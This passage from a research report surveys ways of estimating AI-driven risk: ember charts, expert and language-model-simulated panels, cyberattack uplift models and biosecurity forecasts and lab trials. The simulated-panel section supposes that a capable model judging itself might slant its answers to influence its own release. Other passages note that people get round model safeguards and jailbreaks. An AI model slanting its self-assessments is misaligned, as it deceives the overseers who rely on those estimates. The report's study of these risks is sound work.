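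Readers can use the scores to see where the experts disagree or might be wrong. Someone who thinks Shanghai's rating is too low can check whether flooding or building density is responsible, and the supplement gives the reasons for the scores for each coast. The reasons behind a direct estimate, such as "high risk begins at 2 °C", are harder to separate.

But a total of 40 means nothing until someone assigns it a colour, and Zommers and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the totals and actual risk needs further validation. The experts also didn't score in separate, independent rounds, so readers can't see how far they differed at first. Oppenheimer coordinated this chapter three years after calling for formal methods, but his team didn't use a formal elicitation procedure. The metrics also left out possible changes in cyclones. When the IPCC reused the results in a later report,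 it warned that risks could be higher if cyclones grew stronger, because the assessment counted only the changes in extreme sea levels that follow directly from a higher average sea level.

Zommers and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that experts score each factor privately, compare their scores and then discuss them. This would suit hospital care, where two specialists might both reach 40 points, one because hospitals patch slowly and the other because their backups are poor. They would agree on the colour but recommend spending money on different things.

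### Who should sit on an AI panel

The land report could recruit from the many people who study how climate affects food and soil. Very few people do the equivalent work for AI. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop considered specialists in the field at risk the most valid source of estimates, but said they were scarce. The participants thought that only specialists who also understand AI could give meaningful estimates, and those people are even scarcer.

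Taken literally, that would rule out most panels. Dividing the work would partly solve the problem. A hospital's head of security knows enough to estimate how long its wards can run on paper records, and an AI researcher knows enough to estimate whether a model can recover when its first attack fails. They would need each other only for the link between the two, such as how much faster an attack would spread through a hospital's network. To prepare, the hospital staff could watch a model attack a test network, and the AI researchers could spend a day with a hospital that had been through a real attack. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice.

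Another option is to ask trained forecasters, who are used to expressing uncertainty as a probability and mostly have no career stake in the answer. Some workshop participants thought the best forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but others doubted they could do so on highly technical ones. A forecaster may be good at estimating how many criminal groups will attack hospitals next year but poor at judging whether a particular skill gets an intruder past a particular defence. Because forecasters tend to rate catastrophes as less likely than AI specialists do, the mix of people on a panel could determine the colour of its column. Publishing each group's answers separately would let readers check whether this had happened.

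Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid here than in climate assessment, because the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that sell them. Jackson and colleagues report an objection at the workshop to letting one organisation provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. On an ember panel, company staff could present evidence and answer questions while others make the estimates. People outside the developers can also have a stake. A firm that sells hospital security gains from a red column, and a researcher who has warned of disaster for ten years may find it hard to choose yellow. Organisers should ask all members to declare such interests and should set the rules for selecting members in advance, as the land report did.

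Some of the evidence will be secret. All eight land experts could read the same papers, but an AI company may not want competitors to see its test results, and a detailed account of how to attack a hospital would help attackers. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which many people could see the broad findings but only trusted technical bodies could see the details. They also wanted legal protection for organisations that reveal a danger before anyone has a remedy for it.

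Tiers create a problem for the elicitation. If three members of a panel have seen secret results and seven have not, their answers may differ because of the evidence they saw rather than their judgement, and the three can't explain their reasons to the rest. To get round this, everyone could answer from public evidence first, and the three could then read the secret material and answer again. The organisers could publish how far the three members' estimates moved without saying why, and readers would at least learn from a large shift that the public evidence was incomplete.

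### Language models as simulated experts

Suitable experts are scarce and elicitation is slow, so several teams have tried asking language models instead. They tell a model to answer as, for example, a malware specialist with 20 years' experience, repeat this with other invented experts, and run the answers through the rounds of a Delphi study. This costs little, and the teams can repeat it whenever a new AI system comes out.

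*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares panels of AI-simulated experts with two human panels. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from an AI model that could solve a given hacking task. Panels of five simulated experts answered the same questions over two rounds. The panels simulated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks by risk in the same order as the human experts, but their estimates were higher and differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points.

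The simulated and human experts differed most on a task called "Unbreakable", for which the simulated experts gave 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. The researchers had ranked the tasks by how long the first human team took to solve them, and the human experts noticed that this one had taken far longer than its difficulty warranted. The language models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty. If so, catching this kind of error is one reason to have specialists on a panel.

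Simulated and human experts agreed more closely in a second comparison, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The simulated experts estimated the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks, and came within 6% of the human experts on average and were never more than 15% away. Even small errors matter when a risk model multiplies many estimates. If five probabilities are each 6% too low, their product is about 27% too low. The simulated experts tended to agree with the more cautious humans, and Barrett and colleagues warn that the estimate of total risk may therefore be too low. The simulated panels in *Scalable Delphi* erred in the other direction, so a standard correction would not fix the problem.

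The human experts in the ransomware study expected risk to rise steadily as AI systems solved harder tasks. The simulated experts' answers implied that risk sometimes fell, which makes little sense and would put a patch of yellow above the red on an ember. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. They may have agreed for good reasons, but five characters played by one model share its training and its mistakes. If their errors are correlated at 0.8, five answers carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, though these models are trained on much of the same text.

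Both studies measure agreement with people, who may also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that groups of human experts diverge on these questions, so even the standard of comparison is uncertain. They also cite research in which language models did better on well-documented subjects and different models gave different answers. According to the background paper for the IPCC workshop of February 2026, AI cannot assign the IPCC's confidence levels or replace experts in judging the quality of research, and general-purpose language models tend towards overconfidence. That may be too sweeping, because models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.1. Better models would probably make smaller errors, but this would not resolve the most serious objection.

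The objection is that AI systems would be judging themselves, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". This could distort the results even without deliberate bias, because a model that lacks information about its own capabilities will lack it in every expert role it plays. A more capable model might also detect that its answers will affect whether a company may release it or a successor, and slant them accordingly. Using an older model or a competitor's reduces that incentive but brings less knowledge or a different bias. Policymakers may distrust the answers in any case, and a hospital that has to pay for new defences can reasonably ask who decided to colour its column red.

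Jackson and colleagues are open to simulated experts because there are so few human ones, but want researchers to validate them and combine them with human oversight. Simulated panels already look useful for testing questions. If five simulated experts interpret "extra deaths" in three different ways, the organisers can reword the question before ten busy specialists see it. Simulated panels could also give an early warning between human assessments. When a new AI model is released, a simulated panel could answer the old questions again, and a large change from its previous answers would be a reason to call the human experts back. This comparison depends less on the estimates being correct, provided the same model simulates the experts both times.

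## Estimating damage step by step: the cyberattack studies

An expert who directly estimates how many extra deaths an AI system would cause in hospitals must weigh attackers, defences and backups all at once. The main alternative is to split the harm into parts, ask experts about each part, and calculate the total from their answers. Researchers have developed this method furthest for cyberattacks, where at least some of the numbers can come from records of past attacks.

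### A two-hour pilot

In March 2025 Murray and colleagues published a small pilot study. They imagined a criminal group that sends tailored, deceptive emails to staff at a large American company, gets into its network, installs malicious software (malware), and then steals data or demands a ransom. They divided this scenario into six parts: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage. The pilot covered only one part, the chance that a group already inside the network creates and installs working malware. They chose this stage because it depends heavily on programming, for which benchmarks exist.

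Their benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In a typical puzzle, the solver finds and exploits a weakness in a program to recover a hidden piece of text. Cybench also includes the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which ranges from a few minutes to more than 24 hours and gives a rough measure of difficulty.

The researchers chose five puzzles that had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each one, the experts read a description and estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

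Twenty specialists received invitations, eleven accepted, and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question, so the published answers on the three hardest puzzles come from five people. They worked in two separate groups, whose final answers average out as follows:

| Fastest human time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
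| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time, which could reliably solve puzzles taking up to about half an hour, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model able to solve all of Cybench, they estimated 40% to 65%. But the five final answers on the hardest puzzle were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, which all fall outside that range because it averages two opposed views.

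The groups disagreed more about criminals than about AI. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware involves many connected ones. It also thought few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and doubt that more puzzles of this kind would close it. They would prefer trials that compare people's performance with and without AI.

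The pilot also probably didn't collect five independent opinions. One member of Group B first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered it to 30% after the discussion. Another wrote that the discussion of the hardest puzzle had shifted attention from how hard it was to how closely it resembled a real network. The researchers had put people from the same organisation in different groups, so employers don't explain the split between the groups. The results seem to reflect two group discussions more than five separate judgements, and a third group's discussion might have led to different estimates.

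Some participants also felt inclined to give higher numbers because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others wanted to know what defences the company had, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model solved the puzzle every time or just once.

### The six steps

By December 2025 Murray and colleagues had developed a full method with six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations in their example, and keep a few that are realistic and in which AI is likely to matter.
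2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at several levels of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into a range for the total damage.

The method centres on the same multiplication as the earlier comparison of two groups of hospitals:

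expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To take an invented case, 100 criminal groups that each make 5 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success, cause 10 successful attacks and $20 million of damage. Suppose experts then estimate how much AI would raise each factor:

| Factor | Without AI | Uplift | With AI | Share of the increase |
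|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | × 1.2 | 120 | 17% |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | × 1.5 | 7.5 | 37% |
| Chance of success | 2% | × 1.5 | 3% | 37% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | × 1.1 | $2.2 million | 9% |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | × 2.97 | $59.4 million | 100% |

No single change is large, but together they almost triple the damage. Each share in the last column is the logarithm of its uplift divided by the logarithm of the total uplift. For a factor of 1.5, that is 0.405 / 1.089, or 37%.

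In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues calculate shares this way and suggest that defenders could set priorities according to where AI helps attackers most. That can mislead, because halving any factor in a multiplication halves the total. If better backups halved the damage from each successful attack, the yearly figure would drop from $59 million to $30 million, even though AI had hardly affected that factor. A defender should look for the factor that is cheapest to reduce, whether or not AI raised it.

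### Nine kinds of attack

Barrett and colleagues applied the six steps to nine scenarios, which they chose to cover attackers of very different strength:

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by deceptive email |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; selling stolen logins |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Knocking a company's services offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
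| A leading hacking organisation, typically a state's | Sabotage of a regional electricity company; sabotage of a much larger one |
| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons and aircraft designs |

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving through it. Experts estimated the chance of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage had succeeded, and the researchers multiplied these estimates. For example, an attack with seven stages, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed about 21% of the time.

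The baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers no noticeable help, so most of its statistics are a few years old. Even for that world, the data are poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide breaches, and sources disagree widely on the same number. A specialist therefore reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for them, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer read carefully, and the other nine figures could still be wrong.

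For the indicators, Barrett and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. One was Cybench, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks at the time. The other was BountyBench, which tests whether an AI system can find, exploit or repair real software flaws. Organisations had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to the people who reported these flaws. The best result available to the researchers for finding flaws was 12.5%.

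BountyBench has no measure of difficulty like Cybench's solving times, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the rankings. The best real AI system had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three harder ones, so the "current AI" in their results is an idealized version of a real system. The researchers admit that the procedure is imperfect.

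Neither benchmark tests persuasion or negotiation, although several scenarios depend on them. In the ransomware scenario, experts had to infer from a model's hacking skill whether the model would help criminals get paid, and many found that hard.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Because of the work involved, the panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert had to make 50 judgements, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, give a range and a reason for each, and then revise them after a discussion under the IDEA procedure. The researchers saved some effort by skipping stages at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human specialist checked these for implausible values.

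The experts' reasons are at least as useful as their numbers, and they disagreed on points that a hacking benchmark can't settle. One was whether AI would increase the number of attackers. Some argued that AI can't remove a newcomer's main obstacle, which is getting established criminals to trust them. One ransomware operation, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, but the sceptics replied that victims take a threat less seriously when it comes from a gang with no reputation. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. They agreed that AI could save gangs a lot of technical work, but not that gangs would use the time for more attacks, since more attacks also attract more attention from the police.

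Some of the experts' answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave identical answers at all five levels of difficulty. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit.

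### From fifty guesses to a range of damage

Barrett and colleagues turn an expert's best guess, range and confidence in the range into a curve that shows how likely the expert thinks each value is, which they can then use in calculations. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For example, a Beta distribution with an average of 2% can peak at about 1% and have 90% of its weight between 0.4% and 4.7%.

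For quantities they use a relative of the Beta distribution called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert thinks that a gang makes at least 3 attempts a year, most likely 5, and at most 19, the average is 7. Multiplying the most likely values together would leave out the effect of the high maximum.

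The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each curve, multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the damage falls in any given range.

The AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase relative to the baseline was in invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI can write convincing personal emails and gather information about targets. An AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks raised the expected damage further. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

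In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage, expected damage fell. The simulated experts' answers suggested that the AI of the time might hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which by itself lowers the average. If a range of 3 to 19 attempts shrinks to 4 to 6, the average drops from 7 to 5 even though the most likely value stays at 5. At least part of the apparent benefit to large firms and arms makers may come from this change in the ranges.

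Barrett and colleagues also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The evidence for electricity companies was mixed, since the number of attackers grew faster for the large company but the number of successful attacks grew faster for the small one.

The size of the increases is the greatest uncertainty. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, they expected a much larger rise in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups differed mainly on the quantities, which the simulated experts estimated to be up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. Because only simulated experts estimated the other eight scenarios, those totals could be far too low as well.

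In the human experts' results, a few enormous values pulled the average damage above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more reliable. Those comparisons also need care, because some of the differences could come from the simulated experts' habits.

### When errors move together

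A total calculated from uncertain factors depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose we are 90% confident that each of the four figures behind the $59 million is within a factor of 2.3 of the true value. The table shows the result if the errors are independent and if they have a correlation of 0.5. Both cases use lognormal curves, which make the true value as likely to be more than twice the middle estimate as less than half of it.

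| Yearly damage | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | $59 million | $59 million |
| Average | $98 million | $207 million |
| Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded | $308 million | $800 million |
| Chance of more than $500 million | 1.7% | 8.9% |

The middle estimate is the same in both columns, but the chance of a very bad result is five times higher in the second. Independent errors partly cancel out, but when errors are correlated, a figure that is too low tends to come with others that are too low, and multiplying the figures compounds the error. An analyst who treats correlated errors as independent will report a total that looks far more certain than it is.

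The factors are probably correlated. If AI is better at technical work than experts thought, gangs will make more attempts and succeed more often. An expert who overrates AI on one factor will also probably overrate it on others, because experts have general outlooks. But some factors may move in opposite directions. If AI attracts many beginners, the number of attackers rises while their average skill falls, and assuming independence would then exaggerate the danger.

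Barrett and colleagues account for the experts' outlooks by taking all the values in each round of the simulation from the same expert. A consistently pessimistic expert therefore produces some very high totals, which would be rarer if each round mixed one expert's view of attackers with another's view of damage. Tying every factor to the benchmark results also captures some of the correlation that comes from AI itself. But the quantities in their models depend only on those results, so the models can't show an influx of beginners lowering the average level of skill.

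Their ranges also describe uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Ten successful attacks with average damage of $2 million could be ten similar incidents, or nine that cost $200,000 each and one that costs $18.2 million. The total is $20 million either way, but only the second case includes a loss that could bankrupt a hospital. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that rare attacks probably cause catastrophic damage, and suggest modelling these separately.

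### Adding defences and feedback

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to represent these connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a set of possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of its causes' states. When someone enters new evidence about one variable, a program recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

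Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get into a computer network. The diagram connects factors such as the quality of AI-written messages and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It doesn't estimate the overall risk, but Jackson and colleagues cite figures from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that show how part of such a diagram would work. In the experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An AI model also recognised 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

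Suppose that 60% of hospitals use a filter as good as that and the rest have none. An AI-written message gets a click 1.6% of the time at a hospital with the filter (3% × 54%) and 54% of the time at one without. The average across all hospitals is 23%. Improving the filter to catch 99% of messages lowers this average only to 22%, whereas extending the existing filter to 90% of hospitals lowers it to 7%. If an investigator knows only that someone clicked, the probability that the hospital had the filter falls from 60% to 4%.

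Analysts can also revise the experts' estimates as new evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of past cases. If an expert's estimate of 2% counts as 100 attempts with 2 successes, and investigators then record 100 real attempts with 6 successes, the new estimate is 8 out of 200, or 4%. If the expert's opinion counted as only 20 attempts, the new estimate would be 5.3%. The choice of weight matters a lot when there are few real cases, as is usually true for AI.

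Barrett and colleagues also drew their nine cyberattack models as Bayesian networks, though very simple ones, so the contrast between the two approaches is smaller than it first appears. Jackson and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, but the nine models show that it can run on expert judgement and that a Bayesian network can supply the curves. The two approaches differ in how much of the world the modellers try to include.

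| | Nine scenario models | Proposed larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Fixed for each type of target; no new defences, and no safeguards on the AI | Variables of their own, such as filters and recovery |
| Feedback | Researchers have to estimate the factors again | New evidence changes all the connected estimates |
| Data needs | 50 judgements per expert for one scenario | A probability for every combination of causes |
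| Results so far | Tentative estimates for nine scenarios | An illustrative diagram |

The nine models leave out new defences, which is a serious gap. Barrett and colleagues left them out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a few months, but it is harder to believe over the several years an ember might have to last. The models also simplify by assuming that attackers have full use of the AI. The researchers defend this by pointing out that people still get round the safeguards on leading AI models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

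The larger networks would handle defences better, but feedback between attackers and defenders would still be awkward to model. Hospitals install filters, attackers change their methods, and hospitals respond again. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so modellers would need a copy of the network for each period, with this year's defences influencing next year's attacks, which would multiply the number of probabilities to estimate.

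That number is already the main obstacle. If the success of an attack depends on four causes, each of which can be low, medium or high, the table needs probabilities for 81 combinations. Two more causes raise the number of combinations to 729. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists both the calculation and the work of filling in these tables as limits on the size of such networks.

Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers have used Bayesian networks where data are scarce, for example to study ecological damage, ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. These precedents show that experts can fill in the tables. They are less reassuring about accuracy, because cyberattackers study defences in order to defeat them, a problem that doesn't arise in modelling chemical accidents. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in the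 reports that would supply much of the data, that a network becomes obsolete unless someone maintains it, and that there is no standard way to convert test results into probabilities. Two modellers could therefore get different risk estimates from the same Cybench score.

### How finely to split

People who build such models disagree with their critics about how much detail is worth including, and are sometimes unsure themselves. Murray and colleagues present both sides. In favor of detail, narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. An expert on hospital networks, for example, can judge how often intruders get past a login system without considering ransom payments. Detailed models also show which stage stops most attackers and, as in the pilot, exactly where two experts disagree.

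But to split an attack into steps, the modeller has to decide how it proceeds, and will miss some of the ways it could. An expert who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network can draw on experience of every method, including ones that nobody has listed. If there are two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try both gets in 51% of the time, but a model that includes only one route gives 30%. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so that their combined answers describe an attack none of them had in mind.

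Errors also multiply. Suppose a model has ten factors and each is typically off by 20%. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. If they are all in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of about 6. An expert who judged the total directly and was off by a factor of 3 would do worse than the model in the first case and better in the second. Splitting a judgement therefore helps when the errors in the parts are mostly unrelated, which is more likely if different specialists estimate different parts from different evidence. A single panel that answers all 50 questions using results from two benchmarks benefits less.

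Barrett and colleagues chose a middle level of detail. They decided against mapping every path through a typical company network because networks differ too much and data at that level are sparse. Their 14 types of stage keep the number of questions manageable, but some questions are still hard because an expert has to combine the chances of several moves through a network into one answer. The model also treats each stage as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent partial success, such as stealing half the files.

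Multiplying by an uplift also fails for kinds of attack that don't happen yet. If no amateurs currently attack uranium processing plants, the baseline is zero, and any uplift leaves it at zero. Someone has to estimate the number of new attackers directly, with no past cases to start from. These may be some of the attacks that matter most, since AI would have made them possible.

Adding up the damage estimates for the nine scenarios would leave out every attack that fits none of them, so the sum would tend to be a lower bound on total damage, provided the estimates are not too high. Some of the assumptions push them up, such as full access to the AI and defences that don't improve. Some scenarios also overlap. The stolen-login scenario includes damage from ransomware attacks by people who buy the logins, which the ransomware scenarios may count again. A government that compared the sum with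 a limit on acceptable damage could treat a sum above the limit as a warning, but a sum below it would not show that the risk was acceptable.

A panel drawing an ember can use each way of asking to check the other. For hospital care, it could first estimate yearly deaths directly at each level of AI capability. It could then estimate the number of attacks, the chance of success and the deaths per successful attack, multiply them, and compare the result with its first answer. The nine models measure harm only in money, so their last factor would have to be changed to deaths. If the direct estimate is 100 deaths and the product is 15, the experts may have a route in mind that the model lacks, or they may have overestimated the danger when considering it as a whole. They should be able to tell which by going through the factors one by one.

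## Biological risk: expert forecasts and laboratory trials

A model that multiplies past attacks by an uplift can't be used for deliberately released pandemics, because nobody has a record of any. Researchers who study this risk have often instead asked experts how likely a stated harm would be if AI reached a stated result on a test. Like an ember, this conditional forecast links a level of capability to a level of risk, but the experts have to work out everything in between.

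### A probability for each test result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. These are some of the experts' median answers:

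| What the experts had to assume | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, developers would keep the weights of leading models private and block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast should be compared with the 1.25% above it, not with the 1.5%, so the experts thought the package would remove about nine tenths of the added risk in that scenario. If anyone could download an equally capable model, only the screening would remain.

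The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of non-experts can make a living influenza virus than to one in which AI does well on a written test, although the first sounds far more dangerous. They may have inferred a great deal from the test result, or they may not have compared their answers across scenarios.

The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', and both groups misjudged when AI would match the top virologists. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the forecast now puts the risk for 2028 at 1.5%.

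### What the virology test measures

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in experiments with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to identify all the correct ones. A random guess is therefore right between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024, depending on the number of statements. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues.

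Experts average about 22%, and leading models in 2026 score around 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Even o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, but METR (2026) points out that this left it unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

A specialist wrote each test question in technical language and included the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense, and carry it out by hand. The test covers none of these steps, so it may be a poor measure of what a beginner could do with a model's help.

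### Novices with and without AI

Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices the same kind of AI help and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran this second trial and randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

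| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Eight sets of biology problems | Five laboratory tasks, three of them core |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest problems | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure | Correct answers | Finishing all three core tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% (5 people) |
| With AI | About 17% | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Effect, with 95% interval | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

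The two effect sizes are different measures, since a risk ratio compares success rates and an odds ratio compares the odds of success to failure. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. On the virology test, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI, which is above the experts' average. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

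The tasks in the laboratory trial modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and received no training except in safety. The AI group could use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

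AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but the interval is wide enough to include anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

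Other measures point to a modest benefit. When the task was keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.42-fold, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right for the models of 2025.

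### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The participants' views support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this. It reports a later reanalysis of the AI group's chat records and notebooks by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The notebooks showed that 29 people had used a combination of materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted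 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made it look as if almost four in five had failed at the lab work.

The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Practical skill still mattered a good deal, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

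How reassuring that is depends on how much skill an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence. They work at SecureBio, which helped to run the comparison of o3 with the virologists, so their paper and the reanalysis are not independent evidence.

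The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that tests only novices could therefore find no effect even if AI was already helping this smaller and more dangerous group.

Newer trials don't necessarily fill these gaps. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's test of its Beam model, in which 20 novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, the test could show whether Beam was more dangerous than an existing model, but not how dangerous either was compared with the internet alone. Reflection says it is in the early stages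 of hands-on trials for more capable models.

### How far a trial should move a forecast

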